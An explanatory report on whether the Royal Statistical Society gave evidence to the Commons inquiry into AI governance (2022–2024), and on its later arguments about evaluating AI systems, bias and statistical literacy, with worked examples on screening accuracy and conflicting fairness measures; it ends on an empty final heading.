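# The Royal Statistical Society and the Commons inquiry into the governance of artificial intelligence, 2022–2024

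## The inquiry and the absence of a Society submission from its record

From October 2022 to May 2024, a House of Commons select committee examined how the UK should govern artificial intelligence (AI). It was called the Science and Technology Committee until 2023, when it became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (under either name, "the Committee"). Companies, regulators, universities, trade unions, campaign groups and learned societies sent it more than a hundred documents.

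The Royal Statistical Society (RSS, or "the Society") is the UK's learned society and professional body for statisticians and data scientists. It dates from 1834, holds a Royal Charter and had over 11,400 members in 2022, according to its *Report and financial statements* for that year. One of its aims is to spread statistical literacy, the ability to understand and question claims based on data, which now include claims about AI systems. It had written to the same Committee about algorithms in 2017 and about digital data in January 2022, so a reader might reasonably expect it to have contributed to the AI inquiry.

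The Royal Statistical Society does not appear in the lists of published written evidence in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), or its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). The lists have 103 and 112 entries respectively. None of the 33 people who gave evidence in person appears as the Society's representative. The Society's *Data science and AI*, an online index of its policy documents in that field, has no entries between 28 January 2022 and 21 June 2023. The Society probably sent the inquiry nothing, but the public record cannot prove this because a committee can receive evidence and keep it private.

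### How written evidence works

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that checks the government's work in a particular field. When it opens an inquiry, it usually publishes a call for evidence listing its questions and a deadline. Anyone may reply by sending a document, known as written evidence, through the committee's website.

The House of Commons (2022) explains in its guidance for people giving evidence that a submission must be original work, though the sender may refer to earlier publications or attach them. The committee does not have to accept a submission, or to publish one it has accepted. Most evidence is published online permanently, and each published item has a reference number. The committee can then quote the submission in its report, which lists the senders at the back. The Government should reply to the report within two months but does not have to follow its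 recommendations.

Those who submit evidence can ask for anonymity, which means the committee publishes the text without their name. They can also ask for confidentiality, which means members read the document in private and neither the text nor the sender's name becomes public, according to the UK Parliament's *Give evidence to a select committee*. The committee decides whether to grant either request.

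Anyone who has sent a document to a committee also needs permission from the committee's staff to publish it elsewhere, and must not publish it before the committee does. This affects how much weight to give the Society's own index.

### The course of the inquiry

The Committee opened its inquiry on 20 October 2022. That July the Government had proposed what it called a pro-innovation framework for regulating AI and promised a white paper, a formal statement of policy, by the end of the year. The Committee wanted to know whether the proposed approach was right. Computer Weekly's *Parliamentary committee launches inquiry into AI governance* (2022) highlighted two concerns: bias and the lack of transparency about how public bodies and companies were using AI. Bias here means systematic error, especially error that affects some groups of people more than others.

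Tom Whittaker, in *MPs to examine regulating AI in new inquiry*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, reproduced the call for evidence. The Committee asked:

- how effective the UK's current governance of AI was, and where it was strong or weak, including for research;
- what would make the use of AI more transparent and explainable to the public;
- how public and private bodies should review and scrutinise decisions that involve AI, and whether people had adequate ways to challenge them;
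- how the UK should regulate AI, and which body or bodies should oversee it;
- whether the legal framework was fit for purpose, and whether it needed more legislation or better guidance;
- what the UK could learn from other countries.

Explainability, which comes up in the question about transparency, is how far anyone can tell people why a system produced a given output. This is difficult with a black box, a system whose users, or even its makers, cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

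None of the inquiry's questions was directly about evaluation, which means measuring how well an AI system performs, for whom and with what effects, both before and after an organisation starts using it. Evaluation was the Society's main theme when it wrote about AI in 2023, and it could easily have raised the subject under the question on review and scrutiny. So the terms of reference would not have prevented the Society from making a submission.

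Respondents had five weeks to submit evidence. The deadline was 11:59pm on 25 November 2022, according to the inquiry's page on the UK Parliament website, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. At the end of that month, OpenAI changed the subject under discussion by releasing ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), which is a model trained on large amounts of text to predict and so generate text. The following summer, the Committee opened its interim report with a paragraph that ChatGPT had written.

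The other event was the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which the Government finally published on 29 March 2023, four months after the deadline for evidence. It set out five principles, covering safety, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest decisions. Ministers chose sectoral regulation, in which existing regulators would apply the principles within their own fields, with no single AI regulator. The principles would not have legal force at first.

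*Oral evidence* (2023) is the transcript of the inquiry's first hearing, which the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held on 25 January 2023, before it was renamed. The Committee held five more days of hearings by 24 May, bringing the number of people who had given evidence to 24. Its interim report (House of Commons paper HC 1769), published on 31 August 2023, identified twelve challenges that any system of AI governance would have to meet. UK Parliament dates the Government's reply to 16 November. The Committee heard nine more witnesses that autumn and winter, ending with Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, on 13 December. It published its final report (HC 38) on 28 May 2024, with a general election approaching.

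### The two evidence lists

Each published document in the inquiry has a number starting with GAI. The interim list has 103 entries but 105 numbers, because two entries have two documents each, and its highest number is GAI0121. The final list has 112 entries and 115 numbers, the highest being GAI0133. That leaves 18 numbers without a published document: 3, 8, 9, 10, 19, 23, 25, 29, 34, 48, 56, 66, 80, 85, 89, 119, 122 and 123.

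Sixteen of those gaps already existed in August 2023, and the Committee never filled any of them. The ten documents that appear only in the final list are numbered consecutively from GAI0124 to GAI0133. Several came from regulators, including Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority, whose officials gave oral evidence in October 2023. The original deadline was evidently not strict, so the Society could perhaps still have contributed after the white paper appeared, but none of the late documents is from the Society.

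In both reports the Committee warned that the evidence numbers are "generated by the evidence processing system and so may not be complete". A missing number may be only a duplicate or an abandoned upload, but it may also belong to a document that the Committee declined, or accepted and kept confidential. The public record does not distinguish between these cases, so one of the 18 missing numbers could belong to the Society. A Society submission is less likely to have been anonymous than confidential, because the Committee would have published an anonymous document without a name, and all 112 entries have names.

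The list includes comparable bodies such as the Royal Academy of Engineering (GAI0039), the Academy of Medical Sciences (GAI0072), the Institution of Engineering and Technology (GAI0021) and BCS, the chartered institute for IT (GAI0022). The statistics profession barely appears. The only affiliation that mentions statistics is that of a PhD student at the MRC Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge, who co-wrote GAI0071.

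The list of oral witnesses identifies each person by the job or institution they were known for, so a fellow of the Society would appear under an employer's name. The list therefore supports the claim that nobody spoke for the Society, but it does not show whether any of its fellows spoke.

UK Parliament's publications page for the inquiry shows only three written submissions, from the insurer Zurich UK, the video technology company Milestone Systems and Ruchika Joshi of the Harvard Kennedy School. All three are among the last documents in the numbering and already appear in the printed lists.

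### The Society's own records

The Society publishes its evidence to Parliament, and its index includes both of its earlier submissions to this Committee. The index has a gap of nearly seventeen months that covers the inquiry's launch, the deadline and the first six days of hearings, which is some evidence that the Society made no submission.

The absence of a submission from the index is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the index covers only the data science and AI category and would not show a submission filed under another heading. At least one example suggests that this happens. The Society mentioned a response on new data-based technologies in law enforcement in its annual report for 2022, but the category has no document on that subject.

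The rule about permission weakens the inference further. If the Society had sent in a document and the Committee had decided not to publish it, the Society would have needed the Committee's permission to put it on its own website. An unpublished submission, which remains possible, would therefore probably be missing from both the index and the Committee's lists, so the two absences are not independent.

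Annual reports are a better check, because a charity can mention that it answered an inquiry without reproducing its answer. A submission that met the deadline would belong in the 2022 report. In that report, the trustees named responses on Covid-19, reproducibility and research integrity, health data in research, and law enforcement technology. They did not name AI governance, but they presented the list as examples from a wide range, so the omission is only weak evidence that the Society made no submission.

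The Royal Statistical Society's *Report and financial statements* for the following year is more specific about AI. In it, the Society's president, Andrew Garrett, named two responses, one to the Government's white paper and one to a House of Lords inquiry into LLMs. The trustees also mentioned a response to a Commons select committee, but that inquiry concerned the UK's evidence base, meaning official statistics. The Society would probably have mentioned a submission to the Commons inquiry on AI if it had made one that year.

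BCS (2022) published its submission on its website and said it had sent it on 25 November, the day of the deadline. Web searches found no published submission from the Society.

The main evidence that the Society sent nothing is the Committee's two lists, with some support from the annual report for 2023 and rather less from the index. It is possible that the Society, which normally publishes its evidence, asked for confidentiality on a subject of general policy, or that its submission was turned down or withheld, but this seems unlikely. Either way, there is no document to quote, and any argument credited to the Society's evidence to this inquiry must come from somewhere else.

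### Documents that could pass for a submission

Several of the Society's other submissions could explain such a mix-up, since it has written to the same Committee on related subjects and to other bodies on the same subject. Committee names add to the confusion. The Royal Statistical Society's *From student loans to AI in the NHS*, a news item from 2026, announced evidence to a "Science and Technology Committee", a name that the Commons committee had given up three years earlier.

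| Date | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2017 | Commons Science and Technology Committee | Algorithms in decision-making |
| 24 September 2017 | House of Lords select committee on AI | Implications of AI |
| 28 January 2022 | Commons Science and Technology Committee | Digital data and the right to privacy |
| 21 June 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The AI white paper |
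| 5 September 2023 | House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee | Large language models |
| 7 October 2024 | Chi Onwurah, new chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | The Society's work on AI |
| 20 April 2026 | "Science and Technology Committee" | Innovation in the NHS, including AI |

Only the papers of June and September 2023, in which the Society set out its views on AI, date from the months of the inquiry.

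## Validation and explainability: the Society's case for testing AI systems

The Society's main argument in the two papers it wrote on AI during the inquiry was that the UK lacked good methods for finding out whether AI systems worked. In its *RSS response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology white paper* (2023), it told ministers that the most important issue they had left out was "evidence standards and evaluation methods". More and more businesses would want to use AI, and they needed an agreed way to measure what it did for them.

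The Society wanted users to be able to judge both a developer's claims about a system and the system's conclusion in a particular case. Validation checks the developer's claims by testing the system on data and in settings that its makers did not use to build it. Even a good validation study does not show whether the system is right in a particular case. A hospital may know that a program reads 95% of scans correctly and still not know whether to trust its reading of one patient's scan.

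In September 2023 the Royal Statistical Society applied the argument to LLMs in *RSS evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee inquiry*. By then the Government had set up a taskforce with early access to some companies' models. The Society welcomed this but thought the problem needed a dedicated centre.

### The comparison with medicine

In its June response, the Society drew on three episodes from medical history. The first was thalidomide, a sedative many women took for morning sickness, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. The Society argued that before the disaster, claims about drugs rested on authority rather than properly controlled trials, and it thought AI was heading back to the same position.

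The second was the NHS Health Technology Assessment programme. In the early 1990s there was money for many medical trials, but no centre of expertise in weighing the costs of treatments against their benefits. The NHS started the programme in 1993 to fill that gap, and the Society credited it with making the UK a world leader in evaluating health care.

The third was RECOVERY, the British trial that tested several Covid-19 treatments side by side. It ruled out hydroxychloroquine and showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. The Society put the number of lives saved at "possibly a million" but gave no source. It also described the dose as high, although the dose that worked in the trial was low.

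These episodes support different remedies. After thalidomide, governments made companies show that a drug was safe and effective before selling it. The 1993 programme used public money to find out which treatments were worth buying, and RECOVERY was a single well-designed trial. The Society's 2023 request, for a publicly funded centre working on methods, was closest to the 1993 programme. Thalidomide, its most vivid example, was the furthest from that request, because none of its priorities for the white paper was a rule against selling untested AI. The Society moved closer to the thalidomide remedy in *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026), where it asked for regulators to have the power to make companies produce evidence about high-risk systems.

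The comparison holds best for the buyers. Schools and hospitals know much less about a product than its seller does, and few could run a proper trial themselves. All would gain from a reliable testing method, but none has much reason to pay for developing one.

The comparison with drug trials is weaker when it comes to the product being tested. A drug is a fixed molecule, so a trial from twenty years ago still provides evidence about today's tablets, but developers update AI systems, and a test of last year's version may reveal little about this year's. A drug also has a short list of approved uses, while people use the same LLM to draft letters, get medical advice and amuse themselves. The Society recognised both problems in its evidence to the Lords, and wanted testing to continue after release and to be proportionate to the system's purpose. Choosing what to measure is also harder for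 AI. The RECOVERY trial counted deaths within 28 days, whereas the Society admitted that fairness was hard to define.

AI testing can still borrow from medicine. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), which is on the Government's website, covers experimental methods and has a separate part on interventions that keep changing. But testing every important version and use will cost more than one would expect from medicine.

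Testing also has to be paid for. *Evaluating artificial intelligence* (Tarran, 2023) records a debate that the Society held on 31 October 2023, the day before the Government's AI Safety Summit. The data scientist Martin Goodson pointed out that drug companies pay for their own trials, and said that a public institute testing big technology companies' products would be doing their product development for free. He added that the institute would need a licensing system to make the companies take part, which he thought impossible when teenagers could build AI systems in their bedrooms.

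Goodson's objection is strong against free product testing but weaker against a centre for methods, which would mainly help buyers. Although he did not want an institute, he suggested a suitable task for one: creating test questions and keeping them secret. Models learn from text on the internet, where most test questions are published, so a high score may show only that a model has seen the answers.

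### A worked example: medical imaging

The Society's main example for the Lords was AI that looks for signs of disease in medical images. The Society argued that such a system should be at least as accurate as human doctors and should generalise, meaning that it still works on images unlike those used to build it. The system also needs the right balance between sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears.

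The Society gave no figures. The numbers below are an illustration, with 10,000 people screened in each row.

| People who are ill | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ill people flagged | Ill people missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 95% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 90 | 10 | 99 | 48% |
| 1% | 80% | 99% | 80 | 20 | 99 | 45% |
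| 10% | 90% | 95% | 900 | 100 | 450 | 67% |

In the first row, 100 people are ill and the system finds 90 of them. But it also flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, producing 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are right. Raising specificity to 99% cuts the false alarms to 99, so about 48% of alarms are right.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more ill people, because the simplest way to do it is to raise the system's threshold for flagging someone. The third row, which assumes that sensitivity falls to 80%, has 396 fewer false alarms and 10 more missed cases than the first. Statistical methods alone cannot settle whether that is a good exchange, because it depends on how dangerous the disease is and how unpleasant the follow-up tests are.

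Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The first system classifies about 95% of people correctly, but a useless program that cleared everybody would score 99%.

The last row shows why generalisation matters. It puts the system from the first row in a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, and two-thirds of its alarms are right. Results from one setting can therefore mislead buyers in another, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Sensitivity and specificity often change too, because scanners and patients differ. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) recommended that anyone using AI for high-stakes decisions should check whether the new data resemble the training data, and should have evidence of how the system performs when they do not.

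The Society also suggested in that paper that evaluators could combine measures of security, accuracy, fairness and explainability into a single score. This seems a mistake, or at least a risk, because whoever designs the score must decide how many false alarms count as much as one missed case, and the buyer may never see that decision. The Society itself warned elsewhere in the paper that a single accuracy figure can mislead.

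### Six weaknesses in testing language models

LLMs are harder to test than a program that sorts scans into two groups. In its evidence to the Lords, the Society identified six weaknesses in current methods:

- benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, often cover narrow tasks and miss broader performance;
- there are no standard criteria, so results from different studies are hard to compare;
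- test data lack the variety of real language, and models that do well on them may struggle in practice;
- much testing happens once, before release, although models change afterwards;
- it is hard to communicate the results to groups as different as regulators, product designers and the people affected;
- methods for detecting bias often miss its subtler forms.

In March 2026 the Society held that all six remained. It called the evaluation of LLMs "fragmented, model dependent and inadequate" and went through much the same list. The Society seems to have carried over part of the passage from 2023, which weakens it as evidence. It still welcomed early access to models for the Foundation Model Taskforce, a name dropped two and a half years earlier. According to the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the report of the inquiry to which the Society had given evidence,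 the Government renamed the taskforce in September 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November.

Other bodies give some support to two of these criticisms, including the one about relying on a single test before release. The Health Research Authority, in *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), pointed to challenges throughout development, evaluation, deployment and continuing use. The Society also had a good new example in July 2026, an AI tutor that adapts to each student, so a test at its launch cannot cover everything it will later do.

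The other is the lack of common standards. An international network of government AI institutes has refocused on the science of evaluation because countries need shared ways to understand AI systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, announced in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that it had made its testing software, Inspect, freely available. Shared software makes tests easier to repeat, but evaluators still have to agree on which tests matter and what result is good enough.

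The evidence for the other four weaknesses comes mainly from the Society. Its July 2026 paper illustrates narrow benchmarks and unrepresentative data with a plausible case from finance, in which a system does well on standard tests but gives poor advice to people with unusual circumstances. The Society gave no measurements of how often this happens. In March it said only that communication was underdeveloped and that bias was difficult. These four weaknesses probably persist, but the Society has not shown how serious they are.

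### What the Society asked on explainability

The Government had asked in its white paper whether organisations would be transparent enough if they made clear when they were using AI. The Society replied that this would be enough only for services sold directly to consumers. When one business uses AI in its dealings with another, people may not know that either business has their data. The Society wanted transparency about the data and where they came from, the code, and the uses of the output.

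The Society's most practical request was that validation evidence be published in line with what it called "intelligent transparency". This means being open without waiting to be asked, and presenting the evidence so that people can find and understand it. The Society noted that some consumer information was already overwhelmingly detailed, and it wanted tests with real users.

The Society added that developers of LLMs should include links to the sources of key facts. Links help readers check a claim and notice when a model has invented a source. They do not show how the model produced its answer, or even that it relied on the linked page, so they solve only part of the problem of explainability.

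The Society also argued that the level of testing and explanation should depend on whether a system advises or decides. It contrasted an imaging system that just answers "yes", "no" or "maybe" with one that makes a recommendation to a medical professional. In the first row of the table, a doctor who reviewed every alarm could catch many of the 495 false ones. If the alarms led straight to treatment, 495 healthy people would receive it.

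The Society did not specify how much explanation each kind of system needed. A system that decides alone can need more testing than one that advises a doctor, without needing more explanation. The doctor needs reasons to know when to overrule a recommendation. When a system decides automatically, nobody weighs the reasons at the time, so its safety depends more on earlier testing, although a patient may still want an explanation afterwards.

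The Society went further in *RSS evidence on Innovation in the NHS* (2026), which described most AI models as black boxes and argued that in medicine the scientific theory or mechanism behind an output should be clear. This fits badly with the Society's own comparison with drugs. Doctors have long prescribed drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work.

A fully inspectable account of how an advanced model reached an output may also not be possible, as Jonathan Everett, the Society's head of policy, acknowledged in *A conversation with the RSS Head of Policy*. The June 2023 request is more realistic, since published tests can show whether such a model works, and for whom, even if nobody can explain how it works.

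### The two funding requests

In its June response the Society asked for a centre for AI evaluation methods but did not name a sum. In September it asked for £10 million to start a Centre for AI Evaluation, which would develop its methods through practical work, such as helping public bodies decide whether and how to use AI.

The second, much larger request was for £250 million over three years for computing power and open-source development, which produces software anyone can inspect and reuse. The Society feared that a few large American companies would otherwise capture most of the value of AI. It proposed £50 million a year to make good progress, noting that the computing power to train one reasonable LLM cost about £20 million. A further £100 million over the three years would allow models five times larger than the UK could then use. The money would pay for a government unit of open-source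 developers, a fund for outside projects, computing power and new data sets.

The Government soon spent far more on AI than the Society had wanted for its centre, but on different work. According to the House of Lords, the AI Safety Institute was to have about £400 million up to the end of the decade, forty times the Society's figure. At the debate in October 2023, the Society's president, Andrew Garrett, said the institute arguably met one of the Society's requests. That was a generous assessment, because the institute's first task was to test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, while the Society wanted methods that any organisation could use.

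Ministers also announced £900 million for computing in March 2023, before the Society made its request, and another £500 million in November. The second sum met part of the need for computing power, but there is no sign that the Society's evidence prompted it.

Both requests changed after the general election of July 2024. In its *Post-election briefing* (2024) on evaluation, the Royal Statistical Society praised Inspect and asked the AI Safety Institute to fund a unit for new evaluation methods. It no longer asked for a separate centre or gave a price. The Society's *Post-election briefing* on open source kept the figure of £250 million but spread it over a whole parliament, which can last five years, and no longer listed computing power and data sets. The Society sent the briefings to the new Secretary of State on 7 August (Royal Statistical Society, 2024).

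### From a methods unit to a possible auditor

In January 2025 the Royal Statistical Society responded to the Government's AI Opportunities Action Plan in its *RSS position paper* (2025). The Society supported the plan but thought it neglected the ordinary organisations that would buy AI tools and need to monitor them throughout their use. It proposed a much bigger role for the institute, as a statutory body responsible for ensuring that all AI in the UK, or run on UK citizens' data, was ethical and used in an auditable way.

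The Society gave this idea one sentence, without costs or a list of powers. Taken literally, it would cover everything from hospital systems to a shop's chatbot, which is hard to reconcile with the Society's view that evaluation should be proportionate. In the 2023 debate, Garrett had himself asked how an institute would get an inventory of the systems it was supposed to evaluate. The idea is absent from the five recommendations of July 2026. By then the Society wanted either the institute or the science department to do the far smaller job of finding gaps between regulators.

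The evidence of 20 April 2026 on the NHS went to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, not the Commons committee that had examined AI governance (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). In its submission, the Society repeated the comparison with the 1993 programme and the imaging example almost unchanged, and again described single tests before release as too limited.

The Society was still describing a UK lead in AI evaluation as an opportunity, which suggests that nobody had created the centre it proposed in 2023. It no longer asked for one by name. In March 2026 it wanted the Government to invest in joint research with industry and universities, and in July it also asked for official guidance on evaluation for the public sector. On 3 August its chief executive, Sarah Cumbers, warned the Minister for AI in a letter, *AI policy and the role of statistics in evaluation and regulation*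 (2026), that the UK's regulatory framework had developed faster than the methods and skills needed to evaluate AI.

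## Bias and statistical literacy: what the Society told government and Parliament

In April 2017, five years before the AI inquiry, the Society gave the Committee its most detailed evidence on bias, *The use of algorithms in decision making*. The Society argued that an algorithm's bias often comes from its training data, which reflect past biased human decisions. It thought that algorithms could also make the world fairer. To find out which was happening, researchers could compare an algorithm's decisions with those that people would have made without it.

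The Society's proposals for dealing with bias relied mainly on existing institutions. Regulators would check the results of algorithms for discrimination, courts would apply anti-discrimination law to new cases, and people who had suffered discrimination could appeal against significant decisions. The Society warned that checking an algorithm after the event was sometimes technically impossible, so it wanted developers to consider fairness from the outset.

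### What the Committee used in 2018

A general election halted the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's algorithms inquiry in 2017, and the new Committee decided to continue it, according to UK Parliament. Hetan Shah, the Society's executive director, gave evidence in person that November. The Committee cited the Society's written evidence and quoted Shah in its report of 23 May 2018, *Algorithms in decision-making*. It had published the written evidence as ALG0071, so in this case the content of the Society's submission is known.

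The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee relied on what Shah had said in person about bias. He told it that a company might show an algorithm its best current staff and ask for more people like them. He said nobody should be surprised if the result was "lots of old white men". He then described Applied, a recruitment tool that reduces human bias by hiding candidates' names and gender. The Committee quoted the warning in its chapter on bias but left out Applied.

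The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee used the Society's written evidence for other subjects, such as the risk that pricing algorithms would reduce competition. It also quoted the Society's view that legislation could not set standards of transparency, because algorithms and their uses vary so much. The Committee contrasted this view with submissions in favour of a right to an explanation of automated decisions, although the Society also wanted that right and the Committee listed it among the supporters in a footnote.

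The Society later said in *New recommendations for utilising public sector data* that the Committee had quoted it extensively. But one of the quotations, "algorithms are valueless without data", was not the Society's. The Society credited it to Shah, while the Committee had attributed it to Dominic King of DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google.

The Committee agreed that training data were perhaps the biggest source of unfair bias. Other witnesses said that a bank's algorithm may turn down a reliable borrower simply because the bank has data on too few similar people. They added that removing race from the data may not help, because an algorithm can use substitutes for it, such as postcodes.

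The Committee wanted the Government's new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) to make safeguards against bias a critical part of its work. The Society had proposed an independent ethics council with a similar advisory role. By June 2023 the Society was telling ministers that the CDEI had been unable to do some of the work they had intended for it.

### Unrepresentative data and vulnerable groups

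The Royal Statistical Society's January 2022 evidence on privacy, *RSS response to Science and Technology Select Committee inquiry* (2022), described how data can become biased when people do not consent to its use. If people distrust the safeguards on their data, fewer will consent, leaving researchers with "highly selective" data. Asking everyone for specific consent can cause the same problem. The evidence did not discuss algorithms that discriminate, but selective data matters for AI because nobody can check how well a system works for people missing from the data.

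In its response to the white paper, the Royal Statistical Society criticised ministers' definition of fairness, which was that AI should not infringe legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair market outcomes. The Society said this was "so unspecific" that it might not protect vulnerable groups. The criticism seems right, because telling a regulator to prevent unfair discrimination does not help it decide which differences are unfair.

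The Society also objected that the principles were mostly about individuals and consumers. Someone refused a loan can complain about the decision but cannot see whether the lender refuses people from her area twice as often as others. The Society was particularly concerned about systems that businesses use behind the scenes. It wanted to limit what organisations could keep secret about a harm once a victim had obtained redress, which would help others find out whether the same thing had happened to them.

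In September the Royal Statistical Society told the Lords that statistical methods could measure bias across demographic groups. In the simplest case, an evaluator counts a system's errors separately for each group and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. The evaluator must first decide which errors to count, and reasonable choices can give opposite answers.

### How two measures of fairness can conflict

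According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, the Information Commissioner told the 2017–18 inquiry that risk scores in some US states had wrongly classified black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate for white defendants. The developer of such a system might reply that a high score was equally reliable for both groups, and both statements could be true.

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. A system flags people it predicts will reoffend. Each group has 1,000 people, but their base rates differ. Half of group A will reoffend, compared with a fifth of group B.

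| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Other people wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

A judge can trust a flag equally in either group, because 80% of flags are correct in both. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

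The conflict comes from the arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *s* the share of reoffenders that the system flags, and *v* the share of flags that are right. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged is then:

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

This gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B. If *s* and *v* are the same in both groups, different base rates must produce different rates of wrongful flags, unless every flag is right. The system could lower group A's rate to 5% and keep its flags 80% reliable, but only by missing 400 of that group's 500 reoffenders, compared with 40 of the 200 in group B.

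The base rates may be biased. Courts record convictions, not offences, so if the police watch group A more closely, part of the gap between 50% and 20% may reflect policing. The Society described this problem with past data in 2017.

Definitions of fairness often contradict one another and no formula shows which is correct, as the CDEI acknowledged in an independent report. It said that data scientists should not make the fundamental decisions alone. Shah had suggested a practical answer in 2017, in which a regulator would specify which measure applied and then monitor the results. The Society did not repeat this suggestion or propose a definition of fairness in its 2023 papers, so its criticism of the white paper was incomplete.

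In March 2026 the Royal Statistical Society claimed that statistical tests could provide "objective thresholds" for requirements that included fairness. This goes too far because, although a test can show that the gap between 20% and 5% is unlikely to be due to chance, it cannot show how large a gap is acceptable.

### The 2020 exam grades

The Society told the Lords that the UK had had an early warning about regulating statistical methods, when officials planned to use an algorithm to award A-level and GCSE grades during the Covid-19 pandemic.

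Ministers had cancelled the summer exams of 2020, and the qualification regulators in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each oversaw a statistical model for awarding grades instead. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a report by the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), the UK's watchdog for official statistics, describes the models. They used a mix of teachers' predictions, rankings of the students in each subject, and earlier results, which could be the students' own or those of previous students at the same school. The grades caused widespread anger when they came out in August, and all four countries reissued them using the grades schools had originally submitted.

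A school's past results were a major factor in grading for at least some qualifications. This helped keep national standards steady, but it could disadvantage individual students. If nobody at a school had earned a top grade in a subject for years, an outstanding student there might not get one either.

In its letter asking for the OSR's review, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) said it wanted the OSR to examine the models and how the regulators had developed them, not individual students' grades. According to *RSS secures review of exam grading algorithm*, the Society hoped the review would set a benchmark for other parts of government as well as education.

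The OSR found that the regulators had acted with integrity and that any model would have struggled to win public confidence, but it did not judge whether they had performed well or badly. The regulators' analysis showed that the gaps in attainment between groups had not widened. Many people nevertheless believed that the models had put poorer students at a disadvantage, and the OSR considered this belief a key cause of the anger. The two views are compatible, because if poorer students already had lower grades, a model could preserve that disadvantage without widening the gap.

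The OSR also found that the regulators had:

- placed a lot of confidence in a model's ability to predict a single grade for each student;
- not fully explained how uncertain the results were;
- exposed their methods to too narrow a range of experts, partly for lack of time;
- checked few individual results before publication, relying on appeals to correct mistakes.

Its main conclusion was that openness, communication and public acceptability mattered as much as a model's technical design. This is a warning for the Society's own approach to bias, because the regulators measured the differences between groups and still lost the public's confidence.

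### Statistical literacy among the public

The Society wanted someone to test public information about AI on people with a wide range of data skills, to see whether it helped them make decisions. In January 2022, it had already told the Committee that people did not seem to understand how organisations used their data. It cited interviews by the Open Rights Group, a campaign group, which suggested that people knew about consent but had little idea what it meant. The Society knew of no quantitative research on the question.

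In 2023 the Society doubted that consumers would trust further information from the Government. In its March 2026 paper, *AI is Statistics*, it nevertheless asked the Government to add statistical thinking to its AI training. The Society complained that the existing modules taught only how to use particular companies' products, and it wanted general training from a neutral source, which partly explains the change. It also wanted schools to teach statistical thinking about AI as part of digital literacy.

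The Society hoped that users would learn to ask what data a result came from, how reliable it was, and how much it would change if they altered the input slightly. Anyone can test the last of these by rewording a question to a chatbot. These habits are sensible, but the Society cited no evidence that teaching them makes people better at using AI. It has begun some public education itself, including talks for school pupils and answers to common questions about AI and misinformation, according to *Our work on artificial intelligence*.

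### Regulators with few data scientists

The Society warned the Lords in September 2023 that many smaller or specialised regulators employed few data scientists. It named the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and social care, the schools inspectorate Ofsted and the Information Commissioner's Office, but gave no staff numbers. It pointed out that Ofcom, the communications regulator, had received an extra £50 million because of the Online Safety Bill, while regulators apparently had to take on AI with no extra money. Ministers had suggested a shared team of AI experts, which the Society thought pragmatic but expected to be hard to staff because so many employers wanted the same people.

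By March 2026 the Society was more specific, and wanted regulators to adopt a common framework for assessing uncertainty, results for subgroups, and robustness (how well a system performs when conditions change). It criticised claims about live facial recognition's accuracy that lacked this kind of information.

Suppose a system makes 50 errors on 1,000 people, including one error on the 20 who belong to a minority group. The error rate is 5% for both the whole sample and the minority. But a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true error rates that fits the data, runs from 3.7% to 6.5% for the whole sample and from almost zero to 25% for the minority. A regulator without statistical training might conclude from the matching 5% rates that the system worked equally well for everyone.

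In its August 2026 letter to the Minister for AI, the Royal Statistical Society asked the Government to build statistical expertise across regulators. The Society wanted regulators to be able to demand evidence about bias and performance across different groups, and they would need this expertise to judge it.

### Expertise in Parliament

The Society told ministers in June 2023 that Parliament was well suited to holding regulators to account for how they applied the white paper's principles, but that select committees would need "considerable development of expertise" to do this effectively. It also said Parliament lacked the technical support, individual capability and structures to oversee regulators' own use of AI.

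One gap the Society identified was in understanding models that were not both autonomous and adaptive, the two characteristics ministers had used to define AI in the white paper. Adaptive systems learn from data, and autonomous ones can act without a person directing each step. The gap matters because a fairly conventional statistical model can also do serious harm, as the exam-grades models show.

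In a reply to the Government, the Society offered to help develop parliamentary staff's understanding. There is no public record that it made the same offer to the Committee. The Society's summary of its October 2024 letter to the Committee's new chair mentions investment in open-source software, evaluation methods and a public register of AI tools in the public sector, but not help for MPs or their staff. Neither *AI is Statistics* nor the August 2026 letter contains a recommendation specifically about Parliament.

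### The claim that AI is statistics

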